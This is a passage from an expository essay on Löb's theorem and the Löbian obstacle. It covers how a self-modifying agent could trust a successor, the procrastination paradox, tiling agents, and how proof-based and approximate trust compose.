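4. An inconsistent copy refutes everything, including G. So G is equivalent to the statement that the copy is inconsistent.
5. Suppose U proves that the copy is consistent. Then U refutes G. The copy can repeat any proof in U, so it refutes G too, and by step 2 this means that G holds. U has now both proved and refuted G, so U is inconsistent.

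Van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel also sketch a proof of Löb's theorem: U proves that □φ implies φ only if U proves φ. U has no function spaces, so it has no general object for "φ implies ψ". They therefore treat implication as the inclusion of one statement in another, and leave open whether the theorem holds for other kinds of implication.

An agent that reasons in U can know many particular facts about its own reasoning, but it can't prove that its reasoning is reliable in general. It also can't change anything, because U has no states that respond to inputs. Dynamic wiring provides the changes but lacks the self-description that the arithmetic universe provides.

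### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites itself is building a successor, so it needs what Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they trusted it because they understood how it searched for moves and knew that the search aimed at winning.

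The same reasoning applies to any agent that builds a smarter one. If the first agent could predict the second's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, says that expected utility maximisation doesn't capture this kind of abstract trust in an agent whose actions can't be predicted in detail. Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that use formal proofs. They think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but consider this the best available formal model of such reasoning.

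In this model, an agent acts only if it has a proof that the action is safe. Suppose the first agent uses the theory T and its successor uses T′. To approve the successor without checking each of its actions, the first agent must prove, for every action, that if T′ proves the action safe, then it is safe.

If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem the first agent can prove this statement only for actions it can already prove safe, so it has to do all of its successor's work in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises it, an agent can trust only a reasoner with a strictly weaker system than its own. The post points out that this is also a problem for an embedded agent reasoning about its own future behaviour.

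For example, let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ add to it every statement of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P". Let T₂ do the same for T₁, and T₃ for T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ needs a still weaker theory for its own successor. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although the process was meant to produce better reasoners.

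### Ways round the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found to extend the chain of agents. Each gives an infinite sequence in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a level chosen at the start. But someone has to set up a suitable sequence of theories, and no consistent agent in the sequence can prove its own theory sound.

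The same paper proposes letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions. In an agent that modifies itself, this could mean protecting part of the source code from changes. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about successors, suggests something similar for machine learning, in which a fixed "meta level" of the learning algorithm would produce an AI that can become very powerful. The drawback is that the agent can never improve the protected part.

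One could also accept Löb's theorem but drop the demand for a proof of soundness. If T is in fact sound, an agent can rely on its successor's proofs just as it relies on its own. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents who trust their future selves without a reason can put off tasks forever, a problem called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each day it concludes that it needn't press the button, because tomorrow's version of itself will make sure it gets pressed. No single day's reasoning leads to a contradiction, but the agent never presses the button. Penalizing delay removes this example, because pressing the button today is then better than relying on tomorrow's version, but not every goal includes such a penalty.

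Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three rules for belief. An agent believes whatever the logic proves. If it believes P and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q. If it believes P, it believes that it believes P. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include these rules, and the paper shows that they become inconsistent once self-referring sentences are allowed. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic has to restrict self-referring sentences or weaken one of the rules, each of which seems reasonable for an ideal reasoner. Van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel derive counterparts of all three rules in U, so an agent that reasons in an arithmetic universe can't switch to such a logic without changing the category.

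#### Trust without certainty

The obstacle concerns proof, so an agent that uses probabilities or estimates may avoid it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its estimates when it sees new arguments, which need not be proofs. Suppose someone shows it an argument that there is a good argument for X being large. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate of X without seeing that second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, but nobody can test the idea properly until it is clearer how such an estimator would work.

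Other work looks for agents that "tile", meaning they choose successors that reason and decide as they do. *Seeking Collaborators* reports a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before one can prove them. A later theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, which an embedded agent can't be. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken this assumption. It finds that if an agent is slightly wrong about which action its future self will judge best, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. The full guarantee requires this error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, whichever modifications it considers.

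Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other, as it does for two FairBots. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, agents in a sequence that all use the same formal system need such shortcuts to trust later agents, but the model's first result is a case where trust fails. Demski and Garrabrant note that the results on Vingean reflection cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which aim for a good enough outcome. After a MIRI workshop on the subject, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* called the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory". These solutions do handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which makes it harder to see what is wrong with them.

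*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also settles for less than proof, replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that self-improving systems mainly lack a functional model of how they process inputs, make errors and respond to their own modifications. A wiring diagram alone doesn't provide this. In the two-part system, for instance, the diagram shows which wirings are possible, but one has to run the system to find that switching loses the bit from step 1.

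### How trust composes

Of these replies, a protected part has the most obvious compositional form. Shapiro and Spivak's organisations already work this way, since signals change the wiring but not the rule that updates it. One could place replaceable parts around a fixed selector and try to prove once that the selector keeps the whole safe whichever parts it connects, as long as they have the right interfaces. If the proof succeeded, the agent would not need a new one for each replacement, but it would still depend on someone having designed the selector well.

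Trust based on proof also composes, within limits. Say that theory T trusts T′ if T proves every statement of the form "if T′ proves P, then P". Suppose T trusts T′, and T′ trusts T″. If T″ proves P, then T′ proves that T″ proves P. Since T′ trusts T″, T′ also proves P. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that if T″ proves P, then T′ proves P. Since T trusts T′, T also proves that if T″ proves P, then P. So T trusts T″. In the earlier example, an agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₀ directly.

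A category needs an identity arrow for each object as well as composites. If the objects are theories and the arrows are trust between them, an identity arrow is a theory's trust in itself. By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusts itself proves every statement, so no consistent theory has an identity arrow. Consistent theories and the trust between them therefore don't form a category, even though trust composes. A framework that treats "keep the same reasoning" as an identity arrow can describe an agent that stays the same, but it doesn't give the agent a proof that staying the same is safe.

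Approximate trust could have identities, because an agent might trust a copy of itself up to some small error. Composing trust relations then means composing their errors too. If each handover to a successor can lose up to 1% of the value at stake, ten handovers could lose about 10%, and an unlimited chain could lose nearly everything unless the errors shrink fast enough.
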